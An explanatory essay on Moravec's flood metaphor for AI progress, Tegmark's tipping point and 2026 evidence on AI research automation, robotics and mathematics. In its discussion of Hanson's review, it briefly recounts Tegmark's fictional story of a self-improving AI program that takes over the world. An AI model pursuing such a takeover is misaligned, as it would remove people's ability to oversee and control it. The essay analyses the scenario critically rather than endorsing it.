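# Moravec's landscape of human competence and the rising tide of AI

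## Moravec's image and Tegmark's redrawing of it

The landscape of human competence is a metaphor for progress in artificial intelligence (AI). It pictures human skills as places at different heights in a terrain, and machine ability as rising water that covers the low ground first. The roboticist Hans Moravec published the image in 1998, and the physicist Max Tegmark redrew it in a popular book in 2017. Economists and forecasters have used it, or similar images, to think about which work machines will take over and in what order. The water level is what machines can do at a given date, and the waterline is the set of tasks that people and machines do about equally well at that date.

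Moravec earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 with a camera-equipped robot that navigated cluttered obstacle courses, and from that year he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the biographical note in his *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). He spent his career getting robots to see and move, which animals do easily but the computers of his time did very badly.

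### The Great Flood

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) is mostly about the speed of computers and covers the landscape only at the end, under the heading "The Great Flood". The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* received the paper in December 1997 and published it in its first volume.

In Moravec's passage, the lowlands are labeled "arithmetic" and "rote memorization", the foothills are theorem proving and chess, and the high peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Moravec also wrote that everybody lives on the peaks, while the rest of the terrain takes great effort to reach and only a few people work each patch of it.

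Moravec wrote that the flood began to drown the lowlands about half a century earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks but left most people dry. By 1997 it had reached the foothills. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May of that year. In 1996 a program called EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in Boolean algebra that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. Moravec thought that, at the present rate, the peaks would be submerged within another half century, or by about 2047. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040. Both dates fall well after the 2020s, when he expected cheap computers to have enough power for the job.

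### Why the terrain has this shape

Computers are universal machines, meaning that any of them can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. Moravec wrote that their potential "extends uniformly over a boundless expanse of tasks", which is why the water in his image has a flat surface. The land varies in height because people are strong at what survival long required and weak at everything far removed from it.

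Moravec explained the evolutionary half in *Rise of the Robots*. Ancestral animals had to find food, escape predators, mate and protect offspring, repeatedly and well. Those tasks depended on recognising things and finding the way, and hundreds of millions of years of selection made the brain an extremely refined special-purpose computer for them, while calculation had no bearing on survival. Language later turned a small part of the brain into something like a universal machine, which can follow arbitrary instructions, but only clumsily. People handle digits as complicated shapes, so they take minutes and use hundreds of billions of neurons to do a sum that a few hundred neurons, suitably rewired, could do in milliseconds. Even rare mental arithmetic prodigies are only about 100 times faster than the average person, while computers are millions or billions of times faster. In another article,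 Moravec called people "veteran overachievers at perception and navigation" and underachievers at longhand calculation.

The result is the pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that programmers could fairly easily get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but found it difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, also AI researchers, made the same observation in the 1980s. Not everyone accepts it as a general rule, but it has a simple explanation. A task feels easy when the brain has a great deal of dedicated machinery for it, and a programmer has to reproduce that machinery. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to its height in the landscape, and tasks that feel harder often sit lower. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) compares multiplying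 314,159 by 271,828 with recognising a friend in a photograph. The multiplication feels much harder, yet computers far outdid people at arithmetic decades before they could match them at recognising images.

Moravec returned to the subject in *Ripples and Puddles* with a different water image. Calculation and other step-by-step thinking are ripples on the surface of a deep and turbulent pool. A clerk finds calculation hard mainly because he must suppress everything else his mind is doing, such as noticing the smell of the ink and the noise down the hall, or worrying about his family. A machine with no depths has nothing to suppress. But the depths sometimes help, as when a mathematician's feel for lines, shapes and symmetries guides a geometric proof. Moravec thought that truly creative work owes more to such intuition than to overt procedure. This makes it harder to place theorem proving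 among the foothills, because the part that a program can do by massive search lies low, but the part that draws on a trained eye may lie much higher.

The claim about computers is weaker than it looks, because universality concerns what a machine can do with unlimited time and memory. It does not imply that all tasks require equal resources, as the flat surface nearly assumes. Moravec noted that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one specialised for the task. He also named a finding that would count against his view. If robots one day had computers as powerful as the whole brain and still could not match some animal or human skill, he wrote in 1999, then brains would have some fundamental ability that computers lack. He saw no evidence of such an ability.

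### Minds in machines

Moravec also used the landscape in the same pages to predict when people would start to see minds in machines. Few people work in the foothills, so the public has to rely on reports from those who do. In 1997, Kasparov described an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue and at times worried that humans were secretly feeding it ideas. According to Moravec, mathematicians who examined EQP's proof had a similar impression of creativity.

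Moravec argued that such reports had come from the lowlands decades earlier, when the first computers were called "giant brains" and inspired the first generation of AI research. The impression of intelligence faded, partly because computers proved so stupid at everything other than arithmetic, and partly because people do arithmetic on paper in visible steps, which makes it look mechanical whoever does it. The steps behind a good chess move are complex and hidden, so onlookers who can follow the play use words like "strategy" and "understanding" to describe it, and they use the same words when a machine surprises them in the same meaningful way. Deep Blue's builders, who knew its search routines, did not claim that it was intelligent, and Moravec expected engineers to be the last to admit that advanced robots have minds.

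Moravec predicted from this that as the water reaches more crowded heights, more people will be able to judge the machines for themselves, and the sense of a thinking presence will spread. Once the highest peaks are under water, he wrote, the presence of minds in machines will be "self-evident".

Moravec combines two claims there. The first is a prediction about what people will believe, which polls could check. The second is that the belief would be true. For the second claim, he relied on a premise he had stated in discussing Kasparov, that the evidence for a mind lies in a machine's performance and not in its makeup. A reader who thinks makeup matters could accept that machines will advance as Moravec predicted and still deny that they will have minds.

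### The book and the arks

Moravec answers the flood in a single sentence of the paper, proposing that people build arks as the day nears and "adopt a seafaring life". He cites his own forthcoming book, which Oxford University Press published as *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. The book is usually dated 1999, although Kirkus Reviews (1998) gave its publication date as 1 November 1998.

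The paper and the book overlap heavily. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that the article read like a chapter of a book for a popular audience, and Moravec replied that it was one. The chapter is very probably the third. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of chapter 3, links to the paper and has the same comparison of the human retina with computer vision programs and the same graphs, under nearly the same captions. So the flood passage is most likely in that chapter too.

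The arks seem to refer to a later part of the book. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* describes chapter 5 as advice on arranging "a comfortable retirement" for humanity. People would create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to protect and support their makers, much as some grown children look after elderly parents. The synopsis doesn't use the word "ark", so this connection is an inference, but it fits the metaphor because an ark floats on the same water that floods the land.

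In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of the book, Case (2000) reports that Moravec's model was the oil-rich states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do the labour that robots would do later. Citizens there get free education and lifelong health care, take undemanding government jobs and retire early. Moravec thought people were well suited to such a life because Stone Age villagers typically worked only two to four hours a day. In the book's first chapter, *Escape Velocity*, Moravec (1998) writes that people evolved over more than a million years for something like village life, and that culture then changed much too fast for biology to keep up. Automation would let people return to that kind of life.

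Moravec expected this retirement to last only "for a while", with tame machines looking after people, and held that the future belongs to the "wild" ones. This did not alarm him much, because he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring. Readers who know the arks only from the paper will take them for a rescue, but in the book they look more like a pleasant last stage.

### Tegmark's version

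Tegmark, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the passage to a much larger audience. He quotes it in the second chapter of *Life 3.0*, from the line about universal machines to the one about arks, and illustrates it in figure 2.2 as a terrain with a rising sea. He adds that the sea has kept rising since Moravec wrote, and that some of the foothills, including chess, were submerged long ago.

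The quotation leaves out only one sentence, which places everybody on the mountaintops and only a few people on each patch below. That sentence ties height to human ability. Moravec's peaks are high because people are good at the tasks there, whereas Tegmark writes in his figure caption that elevation "represents difficulty for computers".

Tegmark's surrounding text quotes Moravec's labels and adds tasks that are not on Moravec's list. One is image recognition, which belongs with the perceptual skills that Moravec thought hardest for machines. Tegmark could already report it at human level in 2017. Another is the design of AI itself, which Tegmark made the tipping point. Humans did not evolve a special ability to design AI, so by Moravec's reasoning the task should lie well below the peaks. On Tegmark's reading, its height depends on how hard it is for machines, which is an open question.

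The two meanings are related, and a little notation shows how. Let H(t) be the computing power that a person in effect brings to task t, in Moravec's unit of a million instructions per second (MIPS). Let W be the general computing power of a machine, and let e(t) be how effectively the machine's programs and special hardware turn that power into performance at t. The machine draws level with the person when

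e(t) × W = H(t), or W = H(t) / e(t).

Moravec's height is H(t), human strength at task t. Tegmark's is H(t) / e(t), how hard it is for a machine to do what a person does. The two heights rank all tasks in the same order if e is the same for every task, as Moravec's word "uniformly" implies, but the rankings can differ if e varies between tasks.

Chess shows the gap in Moravec's own numbers. He estimated that Deep Blue's special chips made it equal to a 3-million-MIPS computer at chess, while its general-purpose power was only about 1,000 MIPS. The chips raised e for chess about three thousandfold, so chess went under water long before general-purpose computers had the power its human height required. A task can also stay dry long after its human height would have put it under water. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program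 knows, and faster processors may not help with those.

Moravec had no independent way to measure how much brainpower Kasparov brought to chess. He took the figure from the machine that had matched Kasparov, then judged it plausible that a player of that class could use about a thirtieth of his brainpower on the game. At least for chess, then, Moravec based the height of the landscape on what a machine needed to match a human, which is also how Tegmark defines it.

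The meanings of elevation differ most for tasks that nobody does well, such as forecasting the weather on a given day three months ahead. People have almost no skill at this, so on Moravec's terrain the task is deep lowland. Taken literally, the caption in *Life 3.0* makes it a mountain, because computers find it very hard. In the TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark (2018) removed the ambiguity by calling the terrain an "abstract landscape of tasks" and defining elevation as how hard it is for AI to do each task at human level. Under this definition the forecast is lowland again, because a machine can easily match a person's poor guesses. A task is under water when machines have caught up with people at it, whether or not anybody can do it well.

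In the talk, Tegmark also gives the flood an end point. The water covers everything when AI matches human intelligence at all tasks, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Anyone who says there will always be jobs that humans do better than machines is therefore saying that AGI will never come. The second chapter of *Life 3.0* uses much the same standard, the ability to accomplish any goal at least as well as humans, but the book also gives a narrower definition that covers only any "cognitive task". The difference matters because two of Moravec's three peaks are locomotion and hand-eye coordination. If those do not count as cognitive, AGI in the narrower sense could arrive while both peaks were still above the water.

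## What raises the water, and how fast

For Moravec, the water is computing power. He based the date of the flood on how much computing the human brain does and how quickly the price of that much computing would fall.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes the whole picture about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. To keep up with the retina, a computer therefore needs

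100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS.

The retina figure comes from comparing tissue with programs that do roughly the same thing. Extending it to the whole brain is much less certain, because that assumes a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, and that programs could imitate both equally efficiently. Moravec meant the figure for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, and thought it probably too low for simulating neurons one by one. By the paper's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would have given only 1 million MIPS. Moravec (2004), in *Robot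 Predictions Evolution*, explained that he preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated the machine at 3 million MIPS for chess because it examined 200 million positions per second, and programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position. That is 1/30 of his estimate for the brain, so the two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible. But if the brain estimate had been ten times lower, the share would have been about a third, which might have seemed plausible too.

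The 1998 figure was the latest in a series:

| When | Estimate for the brain | Basis | Machine Moravec had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 million MIPS | Switching operations in brains and circuits | A million linked microprocessors, after about ten years and a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | 10 million MIPS | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
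| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer before 2030 |

The estimate rose a hundredfold and the date slipped by more than forty years. Most of the slip came from a change in Moravec's assumptions about money, so it doesn't count much against the method. The early date assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and by the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for one. After that he asked when the computing power would be cheap. He argued that a machine with humanlike abilities makes economic sense only when it costs less than a person, and he took $1,000 as a reasonable price for its "brain".

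### The record of the hardware forecast

In 1990, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS. For it to buy 100 million MIPS by 2030, performance would have to double between 26 and 27 times in forty years, or once every 18 months. Moravec thought computers were doubling in performance every 12 months by the late 1990s, so his forecast allowed for a slowdown. At one doubling every 18 months, a hundredfold error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by only ten years.

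The hardware forecast has held up well. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card at $999. It can do about 56 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, and several times as many in the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs often use. If one operation counts as one instruction, that is at least 56 million MIPS, more than half of Moravec's target, five years before his deadline.

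The comparison makes the card look somewhat better than it is, because the card reaches that speed only when it can do the same operation on many numbers at once, and it needs a computer around it. The card falls further short in memory. Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses hold the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, and he expected a humanlike machine to need about a megabyte for each MIPS. The card has 16,000 megabytes, about 6,000 times too few. In 1999 he set a test for his view, which was whether a robot with a computer as powerful as the whole brain would still fail to match some human skill. That test does not yet apply to cheap machines, because they have roughly the speed he asked for but far too little memory.

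### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet AI made little progress. This looks like evidence against Moravec's view that computing power raises the water, but he answered that AI researchers never got the faster machines.

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which gave them a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Then funding tightened, the number of research groups grew, and they used better technology to buy cheaper computers rather than faster ones. In the 1970s they used PDP-10 computers with just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought a 1 MIPS Vax for $100,000, and a few years later individual researchers had $10,000 workstations with about the same power. Moravec estimates that 1 MIPS barely matches an insect's brain. The power available to a single program started to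 double every year only after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs that could read print, recognise speech and drive across country appeared in the same years.

Chess was the main visible exception and is Moravec's best evidence. Computer companies wanted the publicity, so they gave chess programmers time on their best machines throughout the stall. Over forty years, chess programs improved steadily from beginner to world champion as the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold, with only a handful of good ideas. This is close to a natural experiment, but not a clean one, because chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers, and searching through moves works well in chess.

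### Hardware without the programs

Many AI researchers at the time held the opposite view. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's doctoral adviser, wrote that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Hanson objected to the 1998 paper on the grounds that many AI problems were limited by what a program knows. Faster hardware doesn't fix a bad program, and an estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't show how to write a better one.

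Moravec had been arguing against this view since the 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he compared AI to flight. Engineers with weak engines had to design nearly perfect wings, but "with enough power anything will fly", so engineers with powerful engines could work out the aerodynamics afterwards by experimenting with bad aeroplanes. More computing power would likewise let researchers test schemes that had been too slow to run and learn from the results what to improve. On this argument, AI still needs good software, but people need better hardware to find it.

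The 1998 paper also describes a division of labour in which big computers at a factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power that fits in a robot, would learn from large sets of examples under human supervision. They would distil the results into efficient programs, which the makers would copy into any number of smaller machines. Unlike an animal, which has to learn for itself, every copy would be "born" fully educated. This is a good description of how companies now make AI models. The division of labour also makes the $1,000 forecast less useful for dating any advance, because the machine that runs a program may be thousands of times cheaper than the one that produced it.

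Moravec was right that more computing power would make learning work, but better data and better models have also raised the water since. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, improved at a fixed amount of computing. They trained small models on different combinations of the published methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Since the two gains were mostly independent, they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or one doubling every 13 months, which is faster than the 18-month doubling that Moravec's price forecast required.

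The result comes from small models, and Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may matter less for large ones. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which their measure misses. But even a much smaller gain would make Moravec's MIPS a poor gauge of the water level. In the notation introduced earlier, he forecast W, the computing power. Much of the recent rise has come from e, how effectively programs use that power, and e may not rise equally for every task.

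### Tegmark's tipping point

Tegmark's tipping point adds the idea that above a certain level the water raises itself, as AI starts to improve itself. Moravec had suggested something similar in 1978, when he imagined "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement", and Tegmark marked it on the map.

Tegmark's argument starts from the premise that designing AI is itself a task with a height in the landscape. This is hard to deny, since people already do it. The water must then reach that height, which it will if Moravec was right that every task will eventually flood. From then on, machines drive the rise instead of people, by improving machines. Tegmark expects this change to be dramatic. For that to happen, the machines must be faster, cheaper or easier to copy than the people they replace, because a machine that was merely equal to the present staff would leave the pace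 unchanged. Each improvement must also make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder, and nothing else, such as the supply of computers for experiments, can hold back progress.

Tegmark also proposed that the level needed for AI design is the threshold for universal intelligence. Given enough time and resources, a machine above this threshold could make itself able to accomplish any goal as well as any other intelligent entity. So once the water covers AI design, it must eventually cover the rest of the landscape.

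Robin Hanson, the economist who had commented on Moravec's paper, criticized this last idea in "Tegmark's Book of Foom", his 2017 review of *Life 3.0* on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the book's opening story, a small team starts a program that is good only at programming AI. It redesigns itself four times in five hours, soon learns other skills without vast hardware or large sets of examples, and eventually takes over the world. Hanson thought this required a single, simple, undiscovered method for improving a machine's general ability before it improves at any particular task. People do not learn that way; students mostly acquire specific skills and are notoriously bad at applying them to related problems, even to an exam question on the same lecture a month later. Hanson also noted that technology has mostly advanced gradually, with the leading team only modestly ahead, and that Tegmark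 offered little beyond a suspicion that simple and powerful designs exist.

Nine years later, Hanson looks wrong about generality and right about much of the rest. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. That is a general method, and improving it has improved many skills at once. But it depends on enormous amounts of data and hardware, which the program in Tegmark's story did without, and several companies have the method.

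### A sudden fall in loss

Pachocki's article also contains the best public data on whether the water has begun to rise faster. OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models predict a fixed set of text from its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. For a text of N pieces, it is

L = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(each piece, given the pieces before it),

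where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. One would expect a break like this if machines had started to speed up AI design.

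The break is also what one would expect if OpenAI had been stuck and then caught up. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that was already available. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model called Spud, from about the time of the break, as two years of research coming to fruition together. This explanation fits well with a finding reported in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The same post says the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Its author doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test data is small.

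The curve should flatten again if the rise was a one-off catch-up, but stay steep or get steeper if machines are driving it. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell which explanation is right. For now gw's account seems the safer default because it relies only on events people already knew about, though AI help may well have contributed.

Loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) illustrates how much this can matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

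Broader measures have sped up too, again with an undramatic explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that has continued since that year, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately on an index of general capability. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. People attributed Anthropic's speed-up to help from coding agents, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because agents were not yet good enough. If Anthropic got the same benefit as OpenAI, only later, then each company sped up once and there has been no runaway acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that one of four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a test that allows models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Recent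 training has not focused on those conditions, so progress seems to have sped up more in the areas developers were working on.

### One task or many

Tegmark put AI design at a single height, but the people who study it usually divide it up. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates implementation (writing code and running experiments) from research taste (choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions). It tests the experimental part of taste. A model or a human expert proposes experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent carries them out, so programming skill does not affect the result. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI. The score is a compute multiplier, so if the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2.

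Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempts on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. By this measure, AI surpassed experts at designing experiments for a well-defined problem in 2026.

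The same study gives reasons to doubt that the rest of AI design accelerated too. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to how quickly they reached them, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, as is often the case in real research, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Of 540 model submissions, none contained a component that was new to the literature. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of the experts' submissions did either, and these problems may simply reward good combinations of known ideas.

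TasteVal gives the researcher the problem, so it does not test the choice of what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer. It compares models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The experts may be wrong, and safety research is only one part of the field. Still, judging proposals appears to lie higher on Moravec's landscape than running the experiments.

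If AI design is many tasks that flood at different dates, the tipping point becomes a stretch of shore. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows what that does to the pace. If machines do a share p of the work s times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If machines do half the work of research instantly, research goes only twice as fast. If they do 90% of it, research goes ten times as fast, and at 99% it goes a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when machines take over the last tasks that people still do. A long period in which machines do much of the work but progress is only somewhat faster would not show that Tegmark was wrong.

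The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but it may not. A laboratory with cheap, tireless experimenters can test many mediocre ideas and needs less judgment about which to try. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that much of the past progress in training data came from changes that an automated researcher could find by training on different data and seeing what works. In their small models, most of the gain also came from data. Machines may be able to raise the water considerably faster without first mastering the highest parts of AI design, if they have enough computers to run the experiments.

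## Whether tasks can be ranked by height

The landscape requires every task to have one height, the same for every machine, so that machines can do the task once the water reaches that height. This is a stronger requirement than some tasks being harder for machines than others. In the earlier notation, a machine matches a person at task t when e(t) × W = H(t), where e is how effectively the machine uses its computing power. But e can differ between machines. Each task has a single height only if e is the product of two numbers, one for the machine and one for the task. The machine's number can then be included in the water level and the task's number in the height.

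If tasks can be ranked by height, a stronger system must be able to do everything a weaker one can. Suppose one machine can play chess but not take dictation, and another can do the reverse. Chess would have to be lower than dictation for the first machine and higher for the second, which is impossible in a single ranking. One such pair of machines is therefore enough to refute the claim that tasks can be ranked this way.

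### Deep Blue and the speech recogniser

Moravec's own paper contains a similar pair in Deep Blue and Sphinx II, since neither the chess computer nor the speech recognizer could do the other's task. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II in 1992. It transcribed continuous English from any speaker with a vocabulary of several thousand words, and ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry.

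Moravec could answer that he meant what a computer can do with the right program. Deep Blue's general-purpose part had about 1,000 MIPS, nearly nine times the power of Sphinx II, so it could presumably have run a speech recogniser. But this answers only part of the objection, because Deep Blue's strength at chess came from special chips. A general-purpose computer with 2,000 MIPS would have been stronger than Deep Blue at almost everything except chess, yet by Moravec's figures it would have had less than a thousandth of the power needed to match Kasparov.

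Today's general AI models fit the rule much more closely. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, software that lets such models control robot arms directly. AMP1 gives a model camera images and a way to run code, but no ready-made skills such as grasping. The paper compares it with two specialist programs trained on robot data, π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, in nine trials of each of twelve real-world tasks. AMP1, running Claude Opus 5.5, did at least as well as both specialists on every task. The order between the specialists was also nearly consistent. FLUX succeeded in 49 trials and π0.5 in 30, and FLUX did worse on just two tasks, by one and two trials, which could easily be chance.

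The rule has exceptions among general models too. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites findings that larger models can do worse on certain benchmarks and that more reasoning steps can lower accuracy. So the strict rule is false, but it has become more accurate as a tendency since the 1990s, when each program did one thing.

### Height as a date

The obvious fix is to define the water level by what any machine can do at a given date. Deep Blue and Sphinx II are then no longer a problem, because the water covers every task that either could do. All tasks can be ranked in a single order, and the level never falls unless people lose a program.

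The repair defines a task's height by when a machine first managed it, so it is circular to say that machines managed chess early because it lay low. Height can predict when machines will manage a task only if it can be measured beforehand, for instance by the computing power the task needs, its evolutionary age or the effort it takes people.

Moravec tried the first of these for robot vision. He estimated that tracking a white line takes 1 MIPS, following a road takes 100 MIPS, and finding three-dimensional objects in clutter takes 10,000 MIPS. He based the last figure on programs that already did the job in about an hour at 10 MIPS, which works out at under four seconds at 10,000. This is a sound way to estimate the computing power needed for a task that somebody has already programmed, but the estimate applies only to that version of the task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and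 colleagues, 2026) tested five specialist robot programs in simulated homes. Such programs typically run on graphics processors thousands of times faster than 10,000 MIPS. When other objects crowded the target, the best program picked it up only 18% of the time, and a common error was to go for the wrong object. An estimate based on finding parts in a bin was a poor guide to the difficulty of following an instruction in an unfamiliar kitchen.

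At least among similar tasks, how hard people find a task predicts how hard it is for AI better than the paradox would suggest. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard individual puzzles were for people and for three AI models, within five families such as mazes and Minesweeper. The average correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. The models' correlations with one another were about the same, between 0.60 and 0.72. So if people find one maze harder than another, it is probably harder for a model too. The correlations vary a lot by family, though, and for Sudoku the correlation between people and GPT was only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Because the comparisons were within families, they don't help to rank tasks as different as solving a maze and walking across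 a room.

### Moravec's labels in 2026

Moravec ranked the lowest tasks correctly, since machines mastered arithmetic, rote memorization and chess before anything he put on the peaks. Theorem proving is the first task that poses a problem for his ranking.

**Theorem proving.** EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 after five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, or about 150 trillion instructions. The $999 graphics card described earlier could do that work in roughly three seconds if the program could use its full speed. Measured by computation, the Robbins conjecture was in the foothills. But AI did not settle leading open conjectures until thirty years later. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model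 solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

Larger results followed within months. In September, as Scientific American reported, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, giving a fluid infinite speed at some points. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. Moravec's label covers both EQP's proof and Alpöge's,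 so the tasks under it span at least thirty years of rising water.

Moravec put social interaction on a peak, yet AI overtook experts at one form of it, persuasion, five months before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is only part of social life. *CogToM* (2026) tested how well models work out what other people think and feel, and found that their accuracy on most tasks roughly tracked how often two human experts agreed on the answer. But on a few tasks, the models averaged below 30% even though the experts always agreed. Those results date from January, and newer models may do better.

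**Locomotion.** Robots now run faster than the fastest people. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, against a human record of about 57 minutes. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes. *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that the winner steered itself, but that about 60% of the robots were remote-controlled and one fell at the start line. Later in the year another robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. But a running track is flat and predictable, and *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) says that choosing where to step in a cluttered room is still an unsolved problem. That problem is much closer to what Moravec's evolutionary argument was about.

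**Hand-eye coordination.** The results from Apple's robot arms are the best recent evidence here. These are five of the twelve tasks, with successes out of nine and AMP1's average time when it succeeded:

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube and the banana in the bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 182 s |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in a bin | 3 | 2 | 9 | 403 s |
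| Pour blue cubes onto a plate | 1 | 5 | 7 | 235 s |
| Push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 9 | 601 s |
| Cover each cube with a cup, then uncover the yellow one | 0 | 0 | 9 | 226 s |

AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials. If the standard is completing the task, it is close to human level on this list, and the peak appears to be going under. It is nowhere near human speed, though. It took 280 seconds on average, and for 211 of them the arm was waiting for the model's output. A person would need only a few seconds for most of these tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues themselves say the method is not yet practical.

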